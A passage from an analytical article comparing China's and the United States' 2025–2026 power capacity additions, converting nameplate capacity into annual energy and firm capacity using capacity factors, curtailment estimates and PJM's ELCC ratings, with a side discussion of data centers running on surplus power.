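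In February, the CEC had allowed for a slower year, forecasting additions of more than 400 GW, including over 300 GW from new energy sources, mainly wind and solar. According to Liao (2026), in *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告*, the CEC expected only about 100 GW of the total to be effective capacity, a measure closer to firm capacity. Sxcoal's *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY* (2026) reports that by July the forecast was about 400 GW, with 160 GW completed in the first half. The July forecast is close to the 410 GW that China would reach with a year-end rush like the one in 2025.

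With the same adjustments for 2026, the American plan is 62 GW without batteries, and 83% of that is about 51 GW. GreenTech Lead reports an estimate of at least 6 GW of new small-scale solar, which brings the total to 57 GW. China's 400 GW is seven times that total, compared with between five and six times on the headline figures. On either basis, China's lead is smaller than in 2025.

Chinese plans for later years need a different caution, because they may understate what gets built. The government's energy plan, *新型能源体系建设“十五五”规划* (2026), lists the addition of 1,500 GW from 2026 to 2030, or about 300 GW a year, as an expectation, whereas its target for total energy production is binding. If China adds 400 GW in 2026, it could slow to under 280 GW a year and still add 1,500 GW by the end of 2030. Chinese planners have sometimes set low targets. They planned for 62 GW of pumped hydro by 2025,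 for example, and the country had more than 66 GW by the end of that year. American additions are more likely to fall short of a total based on developers' schedules, so a forecast that compares the two countries' plans will tend to understate China's lead.

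## From capacity to annual energy: capacity factors and curtailment

On matching definitions, China added about twelve times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. Turning that capacity into electricity takes one multiplication:

average gigawatts = nameplate × capacity factor

Multiplying capacity in gigawatts by the capacity factor, and then by 8.76, gives annual output in terawatt-hours. In China, a gigawatt of nuclear capacity produces about seven times as much electricity over a year as a gigawatt of solar, so each country's total depends heavily on which kinds of plants it has built.

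### Capacity factors in the two countries

I calculated the Chinese capacity factors below by dividing Lianhe Ratings' 2025 utilization hours, which cover plants of 6 MW and above, by the 8,760 hours in a year. The American figures for 2025 come from the EIA's *Table 4.08.B*, except those for coal and gas, which North American Clean Energy quotes from the EIA.

| Source | China, hours | China, capacity factor | US, capacity factor |
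|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 7,809 | 89.1% | 91.1% |
| Coal | 4,147, with gas | 47.3%, with gas | 48.7% |
| Gas | in the line above | in the line above | 58.4% |
| Hydro | 3,367 | 38.4% | 34.4% |
| Wind | 1,979 | 22.6% | 33.8% |
| Solar | 1,088 | 12.4% | 24.0% |

Chinese statistics combine coal and gas as thermal power, most of which is coal. North American Clean Energy labeled the 2024 American gas figure "combined-cycle", so it probably covers only those plants, which are efficient and run for much of the year. Peaking turbines, which operators start only when demand is high, have low capacity factors, according to the EIA.

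The widest gap is in solar, where a gigawatt of capacity produces almost twice as much electricity in the US as in China. Sunlight explains part of the gap, because American developers build many of their solar farms in sunny states such as California and Texas, while a lot of Chinese solar is in the cloudier east. Large American farms also tend to use trackers, which turn the panels to follow the sun. China has far more rooftop panels, which are fixed. Rooftop panels produce less per gigawatt than solar farms in the US too. Small American systems produced 93 TWh in 2025, according to Utility Dive, from about 57 GW of capacity, a capacity factor of roughly 19%.

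Some of the gap in solar capacity factors may come from how the two countries rate capacity. If China reports DC capacity, and its solar farms have 1.25 times as much panel capacity as inverter capacity, its 12.4% capacity factor would be 15.5% on the American AC basis. This uncertainty affects the nameplate comparison but not the energy comparison, because a higher capacity multiplied by a proportionally lower capacity factor gives the same terawatt-hours.

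Coal plants in the two countries have nearly the same capacity factor, but for different reasons. China increasingly pays its coal plants to stand by. Qin and Shearer (2026) explain in *Built for backup, contracted to run* that, from 2026, an eligible 1 GW plant receives at least 165 million yuan a year for being available. China's coal capacity rose by 6% in the year to June 2026, but coal generation in the first half of 2026 was only 3.4% higher than a year earlier. If companies finish all 274 GW of coal plants that have permits or are under construction, and coal output stays at its 2025 level, Qin and Shearer expect a capacity factor of about 42% by 2030.

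American coal plants compete with gas, and their use rises and falls with fuel prices. Their capacity factor rose from 42.6% in 2024 to 48.7% in 2025. Their output fell 10% in the first half of 2026, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner.

### Why China's average is falling

The NEA also publishes average utilization hours for all plants of 6 MW and above. Xinhua reported an average of 3,119 hours for 2025, 312 fewer than in 2024. That is a capacity factor of 35.6%. Global Times reported 1,392 hours for the first half of 2026, down 113 from a year earlier. That is a capacity factor of 32% over the 4,344 hours in the half-year.

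The official average of 3,119 hours, or 35.6%, is a useful check on the figures in the table. China's whole fleet generated an average of 1,210 GW in 2025 from about 3,620 GW of capacity, the midpoint of its capacity at the start and end of the year. That is a capacity factor of 33%, a little below the official figure, probably because the official average leaves out small plants, mostly rooftop solar. Weighting each source's hours by its capacity reproduces the 3,119 hours almost exactly if about 420 GW of solar is left out, which is a plausible amount of small solar for a country with 1,200 GW of solar in total.

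The average capacity factor can fall for three reasons, which have very different consequences for a data center. The first is a change in the mix of plants. Solar's capacity factor is a third of the average, so every new solar farm lowers the average even if all other plants run as much as before. The second is slack demand, when capacity grows faster than electricity use and operators run their coal plants less. The third is curtailment.

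In 2025, thermal plants ran for 232 fewer hours than in 2024, wind farms for 148 fewer and solar farms for 113 fewer, while nuclear plants ran for 126 more. Weighted by capacity, these changes account for about 150 hours of the 312-hour decline, and the change in the mix of plants accounts for the rest.

Chinese credit analysts disagree about why wind and solar utilization hours fell. Lianhe Ratings blames weaker wind and sunlight as well as curtailment. Sheng and colleagues describe the wind as good by historical standards and put more weight on demand growing too slowly to absorb all the new output. They attribute the fall in thermal plants' hours to good rainfall that raised hydropower output, competition from wind and solar, and more time on standby.

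Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, told Global Times that the low hours showed generators had enough leeway for the summer peaks. That is reasonable to the extent that hours fell because coal plants ran less, since operators can increase those plants' output, but the part of the fall that comes from adding solar provides no leeway after dark.

### The 2025 additions as energy

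Solar is the largest item. At a capacity factor of 12.4%, its 315 GW produces an average of 39 GW, or about 342 TWh a year. The table below repeats this calculation for each source except batteries and pumped hydro, using a capacity factor of 19% for small American solar systems.

| Source | China, GW added | China, average GW | US, GW added | US, average GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 | 39.1 | 33.5 | 7.7 |
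| Wind | 119 | 27.0 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Coal, gas and other thermal | 93 | 44.0 | 5 | 2.9 |
| Hydro | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 534 | 113.6 | 44.5 | 12.6 |

China's new plants could produce about 1,000 TWh in a full year, and the American ones about 110 TWh. That ratio is nine to one, compared with ten to one in the headlines and twelve to one when generating capacity is defined the same way for both countries. Thermal plants make up 17% of China's new capacity but could supply 39% of the added energy.

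That thermal share is the least certain number in the table. A new coal plant that runs 47% of the time may just take sales from an old one and add nothing to the total. If we leave out thermal plants for both countries, the ratio drops to about seven. But if demand grew enough to need the new plants, operators could run them perhaps 90% of the time, and the ratio would be about eleven. A ratio of seven is closer to how China uses its new coal plants today, while eleven is closer to what they could do for a large new customer.

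The table also assumes that new wind and solar farms generate as much per gigawatt as existing ones, but in China they recently haven't. Chinese wind and solar output in the first half of 2026 was 1,250 TWh, up 9.3% from a year earlier, according to TechNode (2026). Average wind and solar capacity was about 355 GW higher than in the first half of 2025, so the increase of 106 TWh implies a capacity factor of only about 7% for the added capacity, less than half the fleet's usual figure.

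The same calculation gives a much higher yield for the United States. EIA's *Wind and solar generated a record 17% of U.S. electricity in 2025* (2026) reports that US wind and solar farms produced 760 TWh in 2025, 88 TWh more than in 2024. Their average capacity rose by about 38 GW, so the extra capacity yielded 26% of nameplate, about what the capacity factors predict. If China's new wind and solar farms yielded only 7%, its additions would come to about 78 average gigawatts and the ratio would be six to one. Weather partly caused China's poor half-year, so the long-run ratio is probably higher than that.

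All of these figures assume a full year of operation, but new plants usually run for only part of their first calendar year. The EIA adjusts for this by averaging the capacity in service each month. The solar farms that American developers opened during 2025 averaged about 12 GW over the year, compared with 27 GW by the end of it. In China, where developers rush to finish projects by year-end, the roughly 97 GW completed in December 2025 produced almost nothing that year and will add to output in 2026.

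Plants that open partway through a year can also distort a capacity factor. Using year-end capacity treats them as if they had been available all year, which makes the capacity factor too low, especially for a fast-growing fleet. China's wind and solar farms produced 2,301 TWh in 2025, a capacity factor of 14.3% based on year-end capacity and 16.2% based on average capacity over the year.

### Will China generate three times as much as the United States?

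In the first half of 2026, China used 5,090 TWh of electricity and the United States used 2,079 TWh, a ratio of 2.45. China's output will therefore fall short of Elon Musk's prediction, reported in The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, that it would be triple US output by 2026.

The ratio for the full year should be similar. Mysteel's *CEC* (2026) cites a forecast of 10,900 to 11,000 TWh for Chinese consumption in 2026. American generation was about 4,430 TWh in 2025 and would reach about 4,470 TWh in 2026 if it grew by 1%, as demand did in the first half. Three times that is about 13,400 TWh, over a fifth more than the forecast for China. If Chinese output keeps growing by 5% a year and American output by 1%, the ratio will reach three in about 2031. Faster growth at American data centers would delay this.

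Reuters reported that the United States had a third of China's installed capacity in 2024, but less than half its generation. Applying the roughly three-to-one capacity ratio to output therefore overstates China's lead by about a quarter.

### Why China holds back wind and solar power

Suppose a province uses 30 GW at noon and can export another 10 GW to its neighbors. Its coal plants can't go below 15 GW without shutting down. That leaves room for 30 + 10 − 15 = 25 GW of wind and solar. If wind and solar could produce 32 GW, the grid operator has to hold back 7 GW, even though coal plants are still burning fuel.

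More demand at noon, more power lines, or coal plants that can run at lower output could each reduce curtailment. Batteries also help by adding demand at noon and returning the power later. But Chinese companies added only 17 GW of storage in the first half of 2026, 26% less than a year before, according to Qin and Shearer.

Shutting a coal plant for a few hours is expensive, because restarting it uses extra fuel and wears out equipment. In the north, many plants also supply heat in winter, so operators can't turn them down freely. For 2026, coal generators also have to sign annual contracts covering 60 to 70% of the electricity they delivered the year before. Qin and Shearer estimate that this is about half of all the electricity traded on China's power markets. A generator that has already sold its output at a fixed price has little reason to cut output to make room for solar when the spot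 price falls to zero.

Analysts disagree about the main cause of curtailment. Global Energy Monitor (2026) blames both transmission bottlenecks and inflexible markets. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's CO2 climbs 2% in early 2026*, argues that the main cause is how operators run coal plants and the grid, not a lack of power lines. Myllyvirta cites a model of the 2023 power system in which flexible operation almost eliminated the need for curtailment. The model is weaker evidence for 2026 because China has since added much more wind and solar.

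Provincial data give Myllyvirta's argument some support. Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Qinghai, Gansu and Ningxia, which all export power, accounted for 46% of China's estimated curtailment in June 2026. Yet thermal output in those five provinces was 2.7% higher than a year earlier. Full power lines can explain why the provinces didn't export their surplus, but not why their coal plants generated more.

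### Official and estimated rates

China's official measure is the utilization rate, which is easy to confuse with utilization hours. It compares what wind and solar farms delivered with what they could have delivered:

utilization rate = delivered output ÷ (delivered output + curtailed output)

A utilization rate of 91% therefore means that operators curtailed 9%. It does not mean that the farms ran at 91% of nameplate.

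| Period | Area | Solar curtailed | Wind curtailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | China | 6.6% | |
| First half of 2025 | Tibet | 33.9% | 30.2% |
| First half of 2025 | Qinghai | 15.2% | |
| First half of 2025 | Shanghai, Chongqing, Fujian | 0% | 0% |
| January–February 2026 | China | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| March 2026 | China | 8.8% | |

The provincial curtailment rates come from Power Technology, and the national ones from Reuters, Energy Connects' *China's Wasting Too Much Renewable Power as Curtailments Rise* (2026) and SMM's *PV 91.2%! National New Energy Grid Connection and Consumption in March 2026* (2026). Winter rates are often high because wind is strong and factories close for the Lunar New Year, but the rates for January and February 2025 were only 6.1% for solar and 6.2% for wind. In 2024 the government raised the curtailment ceiling for provinces rich in wind and sun from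 5% to 10%, which let developers keep building.

The official curtailment rate covers only losses for "system reasons". Myllyvirta and Qin write in *What drove China's historic drop in power-sector emissions?* that it leaves out some losses linked to market trading, grid-connection conditions and other special causes. A solar farm that fails to sell its noon output may therefore not count as curtailed. Myllyvirta found that reported curtailment explained only a quarter of the fall in wind and solar capacity factors from 2022 to 2025. Weather couldn't explain the rest, because average conditions had improved.

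Qin and Shearer estimate that total curtailment, reported and unreported, was 360 TWh in the first half of 2026, a rate of 26.1%, up from 19.7% a year earlier. They fitted a model to weather and plant output in 2020–2023, used it to predict what the 2026 fleet should have produced, and counted most of the shortfall as curtailment. This method can also count other causes of lower output per gigawatt, such as a growing share of badly angled rooftop panels, as curtailment.

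The estimate is also hard to reconcile with official output. If 360 TWh is 26.1% of what the farms could have produced, they delivered about 1,020 TWh, but the NEA reported 1,250 TWh. The 230 TWh difference may come from small plants outside the data that Qin and Shearer used, in which case their estimate could still be right. Otherwise, some of the electricity they count as lost probably reached customers.

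Other estimates from the same group of analysts are lower. Myllyvirta and Qin calculate that wind and solar output in 2025 would have been 13% higher without these losses, which means farms lost about 12% of their potential output. The official 9% for early 2026 is probably too low, and 26% is best treated as an upper estimate.

The two kinds of figure differ widely for Ningxia. Guo (2026) reports in *宁夏新型储能发展迅速*, a bulletin from Xinhua's economic information service, that the region uses over 96% of its wind and solar output each year. Qin and Shearer include Ningxia among five provinces that lost around 15 to 30% over the twelve months to June 2026. They estimate losses of less than 3% in the eastern provinces of Guangdong, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Anhui.

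American grid operators also curtail wind and solar, for similar reasons. *Section 11 Renewable Resource*, a report from California's grid operator, CAISO, attributes curtailment to system-wide surplus or local congestion, and most of the lost output is solar. There is little sign of a growing national problem, though, since recently added US wind and solar capacity has yielded as much as expected.

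### Subtracting curtailment twice

People who estimate China's usable power often take a measured capacity factor and then deduct curtailment. That counts the loss twice. Utilization hours record what plants delivered, so any output that operators held back is already missing from them, whether or not anyone reported it:

measured capacity factor = potential capacity factor × (1 − curtailment rate)

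Chinese solar's measured capacity factor of 12.4% already reflects curtailment. At a curtailment rate of 6.6%, the potential capacity factor is 13.3%. Reducing the measured figure by another 6.6% gives 11.6% and wrongly removes 2.6 average gigawatts from the solar that China added in 2025. Applying Qin and Shearer's 26.1% to all the new wind and solar would wrongly remove 17 average gigawatts, more than the United States added in total that year.

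If curtailment rises after a capacity factor is measured, the capacity factor should be adjusted down. If the curtailment rate rises from 6.6% to 9%, the solar capacity factor should fall from 12.4% to about 12.1%.

### Can data centers run on the surplus?

China has plenty of surplus energy. The Strategist puts data centers at 1.68% of China's electricity use, or about 175 TWh a year, which is less than half of what Qin and Shearer estimate China curtailed in six months. Even at the official curtailment rate of about 9%, China would have curtailed around 125 TWh in the first half of 2026.

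The problem is that solar surpluses come around midday, mostly on sunny days when demand is low. A site with surplus power for four hours a day on 200 days a year would have it for 800 hours, or 9% of the year. The hardware in a 1 GW campus built at Abilene's cost loses about $8.7 billion in value a year. If the campus ran only in those 800 hours, each hour of computing would cost about $11 million in hardware, while the free electricity would save $60,000.

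Batteries could spread the surplus over the day, but they would have to be very large. To run a 1 GW campus for 24 hours on a four-hour surplus, the operator would need 6 GW of surplus power. The campus would use 4 GWh directly and store 20 GWh. All the new storage in China had a capacity of 351 GWh at the end of 2025, according to Sheng and colleagues, so a single campus would need the equivalent of about 6% of it. On the other 165 days of the year, the campus would need another source of power.

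A more realistic plan is to build the campus near the surplus and connect it to the grid. It would then run all year, using up to 0.8 TWh of surplus power and about 8 TWh of ordinary grid supply. In Inner Mongolia or Ningxia, much of that grid supply would come from coal.

China's government is encouraging this. Its 2021–2025 energy plan treated data centers as infrastructure to build efficiently. Ma (2026) points out in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* that the 2026–2030 plan treats computing as a load that planners should connect to clean power. The largest data center clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, and reports suggest that companies will build more in Qinghai and Xinjiang. Ma reads the 2026–2030 plan as an attempt to create domestic demand for surplus wind and solar power.

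One of the main tools is "green direct connection", a dedicated line from a wind or solar farm to a single customer. Under the May 2025 rules, as summarized by Lianhe Ratings, the customer must use at least 60% of what the farm could produce over the year, and the farm can normally sell no more than 20% to the grid. The farm must also supply at least 30% of the customer's electricity, rising to 35% by 2030. A grid-connected data center can therefore take up to 70% of its power from elsewhere, even under a policy designed to connect customers directly to wind and solar farms. New data centers in the national computing hubs also have quotas for green power.

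China launched Eastern Data, Western Compute, its program to move computing west, several years ago, but results so far have been poor. Some of the data centers it produced run at only 20 to 30% of their computing capacity, according to The Strategist, and Reuters also reported utilization as low as 20%. The official goal was over 60%. Many sites lacked enough fiber-optic cable, skilled staff and nearby customers, and they were too far from users to run services that have to respond at once.

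Cheap power was unlikely to outweigh those problems. The Strategist gives solar prices as low as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the west and up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east. For a 1 GW campus running all year, the difference is about 2.1 billion yuan (roughly $300 million), which is only about 3% of the value its hardware loses over the same year. An operator who moved west for cheaper power would lose the whole saving if the chips sat idle for two more weeks a year.

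## How much capacity can be relied on at peak

A power system can produce plenty of electricity over a year and still run short, because shortages occur in a small number of hours. During a winter storm in December 2022, breakdowns took out nearly a quarter of the installed capacity in PJM's region at the same time, and about 70% of the failed capacity was gas-fired. This risk could not be seen in the plants' average output over the year. The figures come from Wang (2025), *电力可靠容量评估机制路径探讨*, a paper on measuring reliable capacity published by the Regulatory Assistance Project (RAP), which advises governments on power policy.

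To account for hours when supply is tight, planners give each type of plant a capacity credit, the percentage of its nameplate that they count as firm. The easy way to set this credit is to average what each type of plant produced during the tightest hours of recent years. Anyone can check the result, but it misses weather that hasn't happened recently and plants not yet built. PJM instead simulates the grid to calculate effective load-carrying capability (ELCC).

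### The ELCC calculation

The textbook version has four steps:

1. Build an hourly model of the grid. It needs demand in many kinds of weather, wind and solar output in the same weather, and records of when other plants broke down or lost output to heat or cold.
2. Run the model through many simulated years and count the days with a shortage. Raise or lower demand until shortages come on one day in ten years, or 0.1 days a year. This is PJM's standard.
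3. Add the plant in question, say a 1,000 MW solar farm. Shortages become rarer.
4. Raise demand by the same amount in every hour until the risk is back at 0.1 days a year. If the grid can carry 70 MW more than before, the farm has an ELCC of 70 MW and a capacity credit of 7%.

Matching outages to weather in the first step makes a big difference for gas and coal, because a cold snap can freeze equipment and interrupt fuel at dozens of plants on the same morning, just as demand for heating rises. PJM used to credit these plants with their nameplate capacity reduced by their average breakdown rate. That would be fair if plants failed independently, since many would then almost never fail at once. PJM has applied ELCC to every kind of plant since 2024.

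PJM replaces the last two steps with a comparison, which PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings for Period 2028/2029 through 2042/2043* (2026) explains. It measures shortages in megawatt-hours and sets each type of plant against "perfect capacity", an imaginary plant that never fails:

capacity credit = shortage avoided by the plant ÷ shortage avoided by the same amount of perfect capacity

Suppose a simulated grid is 1,000 MW short in each of three hours, two before dawn in January and one on a July evening. Adding 100 MW of perfect capacity avoids 100 MWh of shortage in each hour, or 300 MWh in total. Adding 100 MW of solar avoids nothing in January and perhaps 21 MWh in July, so its capacity credit is 21 ÷ 300, or 7%.

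### Why solar's credit falls as more is built

On a hypothetical grid, demand on the hottest day is 100 GW at 5 p.m. and 90 GW at 9 p.m. Solar farms produce 60% of their nameplate capacity at 5 p.m. and nothing at 9 p.m. Other plants must supply the rest, so the highest value in each row below is the capacity they need.

| Solar built (GW) | Left for other plants at 5 p.m. (GW) | Left for other plants at 9 p.m. (GW) | Highest (GW) | Saved by the last 10 GW of solar |
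|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 100 | |
| 10 | 94 | 90 | 94 | 6 GW (60%) |
| 20 | 88 | 90 | 90 | 4 GW (40%) |
| 30 | 82 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

The first 10 GW of solar has a capacity credit of 60%. By the third 10 GW, the hardest hour to supply has moved to nine in the evening, when more solar doesn't help. Winter demand can reduce the benefit of adding solar to zero sooner. If demand before sunrise in January reaches 95 GW, the first 10 GW of solar reduces the need for other capacity by only 5 GW, and the second doesn't reduce it.

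The example also shows why analysts can give the same solar farm different credits. All 30 GW together save 10 GW, an average credit of 33%, but the marginal credit for the next farm built is zero. Wang explains that PJM and the operators in New York and the Midwest mostly used average credits around 2010 and have since moved toward marginal ones. Average credits treat existing owners alike and change little from year to year. Marginal credits are a better guide for deciding what to build, but they can understate what a large existing fleet contributes.

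### PJM's latest ratings

PJM sets its ratings for delivery years that run from June to May. PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction* has the latest set, and *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2025/2026 Base Residual Auction* has the first set calculated by the current method. The last column comes from *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings For Period Delivery Year 2028/29*, which gives ratings through 2042/43. PJM treats its figures for years after 2029/30 as indicative only.

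| Type of plant | 2025/26 | 2029/30 | 2042/43, indicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 95% | 96% | 92% |
| Coal | 84% | 84% | 74% |
| Gas, combined-cycle | 79% | 75% | 75% |
| Gas turbine | 62% | 59% | 71% |
| Gas turbine that can also burn oil | 79% | 76% | 79% |
| Onshore wind | 35% | 37% | 18% |
| Offshore wind | 60% | 65% | 25% |
| Solar with trackers | 14% | 7% | 7% |
| Solar, fixed | 9% | 6% | 7% |
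| 4-hour battery | 59% | 57% | 19% |
| 6-hour battery | 67% | 66% | 28% |
| 8-hour battery | 68% | 69% | 37% |
| 10-hour battery | 78% | 76% | 47% |
| Demand response | 76% | 90% | 75% |

Most of PJM's simulated shortages come in winter, which explains the low ratings for solar and the surprisingly good ones for wind. It probably also explains the 17-point advantage of gas turbines that can also burn oil, since they can keep running when gas is short. All the gas ratings are well below the 100% that a headline capacity figure implies.

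Wind should lose capacity credit later for much the same reason as solar in the example. As developers build more wind farms, the days with the highest risk of a shortage in PJM's simulations become the cold days when most of the fleet has little wind. PJM's records show that wind output can differ between consecutive cold days. Wind farms did well on January 7, 2014, and worse the next day.

The 90% figure for demand response, meaning customers who promise to cut their use when PJM tells them to, is relevant to the flexible data centers discussed earlier. A campus that can reliably shed 500 MW would count for about 450 MW, the same as 600 MW of new combined-cycle gas plants.

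Ratings can change by eight or nine percentage points in a year, so a difference of a few points between two kinds of plant means little. Gas turbines fell from 67% in PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction* to 59% in the next set. Four-hour batteries fell from 59% to 50% in PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2026/2027 Base Residual Auction* and were back at 59% two years later.

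Owners' income depends on the ratings, because PJM pays for firm capacity in its auctions. The price for 2028/29 reached a cap of $325 per megawatt-day, according to the American Public Power Association. At that price, 1 GW of nuclear capacity earns about $114 million a year, and 1 GW of solar with trackers, then rated at 10%, earns about $12 million. Even at the cap, PJM secured only 138,318 MW, which was 6,831 MW, or 4% to 5%, short of its reliability requirement (PJM, 2026). PJM can still avoid blackouts in 2028/29, but the risk will be higher than its standard allows unless it finds more supply or demand turns out lower than expected.

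These ratings apply to PJM's region and only roughly to others. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest, combines simulation with records of what each class of plant produced when supply was tightest over the past three years. Texas has no capacity market, so plants there aren't paid for their ratings. It also has far more solar than PJM, and shortages on summer evenings are a greater concern there, which should favor batteries. A US total calculated with PJM's ratings is therefore approximate.

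### What a four-hour battery adds

A four-hour battery can run at full power for four hours before it is empty. It stores twice as many megawatt-hours as a two-hour battery with the same megawatt rating. How much it can contribute at peak depends on how long the period of tight supply lasts.

When a grid is 1 GW short for four hours on a summer evening, 1 GW of four-hour batteries can cover the whole shortage, so their credit is near 100%. If the shortage lasts twelve hours on a winter night, covering it takes 12 GWh, or 3 GW of four-hour batteries, so their credit is about 33%. Ignoring breakdowns and recharging, the credit is roughly the number of hours a battery can run at full power divided by the length of the shortage. By that rule, today's 57% corresponds to a seven-hour shortage, and the 19% for 2042/43 corresponds to a 21-hour shortage.

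Long cold spells cause a second problem for batteries. PJM describes a case in which the batteries are empty by the end of the first day and start the second day empty because high overnight demand leaves no spare power to recharge them. A small gas plant running from 2 a.m. to 5 a.m. could recharge some of them and so reduce the next day's shortage by more than its size suggests. An additional battery couldn't do this, so it gets less credit relative to plants that generate power. This reduction in credit grows as more batteries are added to the grid.

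China has more storage than the United States. China Energy News reported in January 2026 that the country's "new-type" storage, nearly all of it batteries, had passed 100 GW. The 351 GWh mentioned earlier could supply about 88 GW for four hours. China also has more than 66 GW of pumped hydro, which can usually run longer than batteries. The United States has about 56 GW of batteries, of which developers added more than 40 GW in the five years to the end of 2025, according to EIA data. It also has a little over 20 GW of pumped hydro, most of it decades old.

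Chinese batteries tend to have shorter durations. The 62 GW that the CEC counted for 2025 holds 183 GWh, according to Zhitong Finance, or just under three hours at full power. Dividing that energy by four hours, to match PJM's four-hour class, makes it equivalent to 46 GW of four-hour batteries. At a credit of 57%, that is 26 GW of firm capacity.

### What the CEC means by "effective"

China has no equivalent of PJM's table. According to Wang, some provinces have begun to rate different kinds of plant, but their methods differ and none has published a clear explanation. The best national figure comes from the CEC's February forecast, in which the CEC counted only about 100 GW of the 400 GW of new capacity expected in 2026 as "effective". According to Liao, the CEC expected that 100 GW to roughly match the growth in peak load.

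The CEC's February forecast did not define effective capability. Subtracting the 300 GW of new energy sources, mainly wind and solar, leaves about 100 GW of coal, gas, hydro and nuclear plants, so the simplest reading is that the CEC counts those plants in full and wind and solar as zero. The CEC's annual report, published in July, supports this reading. In machine translation, its version of the forecast refers to "about 100 million kilowatts of conventional power" (100 GW) where the February version referred to effective capability, and it repeats the remark about peak load.

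The CEC could also have used capacity credits. If it counted conventional plants at 85% and wind and solar at 5%, the total would also be 85 + 15 = 100 GW. The figures are too round to show which method it used, but both give planners nearly the same result. On the simpler reading, effective additions in 2025 were the roughly 110 GW that China built other than wind and solar.

Counting Chinese solar as almost zero at peak is reasonable. Su (2026) writes in *容量电价由分类补偿转向“同工同酬”* that load is often highest in the evening, when there may be neither sun nor wind. Winter peaks are also approaching summer peaks, and in January the sun is down by early evening. Load reached a winter record of 1,433 GW on January 21, 2026 (Kang 2026, *能源保供与绿色转型同向发力*), only 5% below the previous summer's peak of 1,508 GW. China already has more than 1,200 GW of solar, which puts it in the bottom row of the example above.

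The CEC also publishes "availability coefficients", which measure the share of time that equipment was in working order. In 2025 they were 99.89% for solar, 98.93% for wind, 92.77% for nuclear and 92.14% for coal. They can be mistaken for capacity credits, but a working solar panel counts as available even at night, when it generates no power.

### How China pays for reliable capacity

China is starting to define reliable capacity officially because it now wants to pay for that capacity. In January 2026 the NEA and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planner, issued a notice known as Document 114. Su reports that the notice describes reliable capacity as what a plant can supply steadily and continuously through the system's peak.

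RAP (2026) divides the reform into three stages. Coal, gas, pumped hydro and batteries first get separate payments. Provinces then move to one payment per kilowatt of reliable capacity, whatever the technology, and eventually to competitive capacity markets. For now, coal plants recover at least half of their fixed costs through capacity payments, up from around 30% in 2024 and 2025. Independent batteries connected to the grid qualify for the first time. Their rate is based on the local coal rate and how much they can deliver at peak, according to *完善发电侧容量电价机制，2025年新增光伏/风电装机315/119GW* (袁 and 任, 2026).

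Two western provinces have already set capacity payments. In January 2026, Gansu began paying coal plants and grid batteries 330 yuan per kilowatt a year, adjusted for how much capacity the province needs, as Seetao's *Gansu Province implements a new energy storage capacity compensation mechanism* reports. Qinghai set a single rate of 165 yuan for all types of plant, according to GMT8 Press' *Qinghai power generation side capacity compensation landed* (2026). PJM's cap works out at about 830 yuan per firm kilowatt, which reflects how short of capacity PJM is.

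A common rate doesn't help much unless capacity is measured consistently. RAP criticizes the two provinces' schemes because they lack a consistent method of comparing technologies and tie payments only loosely to the system's need for more capacity. Wang points out that payments to coal plants have depended on the maximum output that owners declare, which is close to paying for nameplate capacity. PJM's earlier method had the same weakness, although it did subtract the average capacity lost to breakdowns.

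### The 2025 additions as firm capacity

The table below applies PJM's ratings to what each country built in 2025. The high estimate uses the 2029/30 ratings for everything. The low estimate counts wind and solar as zero, as the CEC seems to, and rates batteries at the 19% that PJM expects by 2042/43. Pumped hydro gets the rating of a six-hour battery. American batteries all count as four-hour batteries, which overrates some of them.

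| Source | China, GW added | China, firm GW | US, GW added | US, firm GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 | 0–22 | 33.5 | 0–2.3 |
| Wind | 119 | 0–44 | 6 | 0–2.2 |
| Coal, gas and other thermal | 93 | 77 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Hydro, with pumped hydro | 13 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Batteries | 62 | 9–26 | 15 | 2.8–8.6 |
| Total | 604 | 94–177 | 59.5 | 6.6–16.9 |

China's lead is about ten to one on the high estimate and fourteen to one on the low one. The high estimate probably overstates China's lead, mainly because of wind. PJM's 37% rating for wind reflects windy American winters, and Chinese wind farms have much lower capacity factors. If we count Chinese wind and solar as zero but rate batteries at 57%, China added about 111 GW, which is less than seven times the high American figure. A range of seven to fourteen is about as precise as the evidence allows, and the headline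 ratio of ten is in the middle of it.

Batteries supply about half of the new American firm capacity at today's ratings, compared with roughly a seventh of China's. Without them, China's lead would be around twenty to one. If long winter shortages become the main risk and battery ratings fall as PJM expects, the United States loses a larger share of its new firm capacity than China does.

The 86 GW that US developers scheduled for 2026 would add about 26 GW of firm capacity at the 2029/30 ratings. Batteries would provide nearly 14 GW of this, gas and wind between 4 and 5 GW each, and the 43 GW of solar only 3 GW.

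Closures also matter more for firm capacity than for nameplate capacity. US owners retired less than 1 GW of coal in 2025, the least since 2009, according to *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026), a brief for the Environmental Defense Fund. Keeping a 1 GW coal plant open preserves 0.84 GW of firm capacity, as much as 12 GW of new solar would add.

The same method gives a better idea of how much spare capacity China has. At the end of 2025 it had 1,539 GW of thermal plants, 448 GW of hydro, 63 GW of nuclear and 1,842 GW of wind and solar, according to Lianhe Ratings. Suppose thermal plants get PJM's 84% for coal, ordinary hydro gets an assumed 50%, and wind and solar get nothing:

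| Source | Firm capacity (GW) |
|---|---|
| Thermal | 1,293 |
| Hydro, without pumped hydro | 191 |
| Nuclear | 60 |
| Pumped hydro | 44 |
| Batteries | 50 |
| Total | 1,638 |

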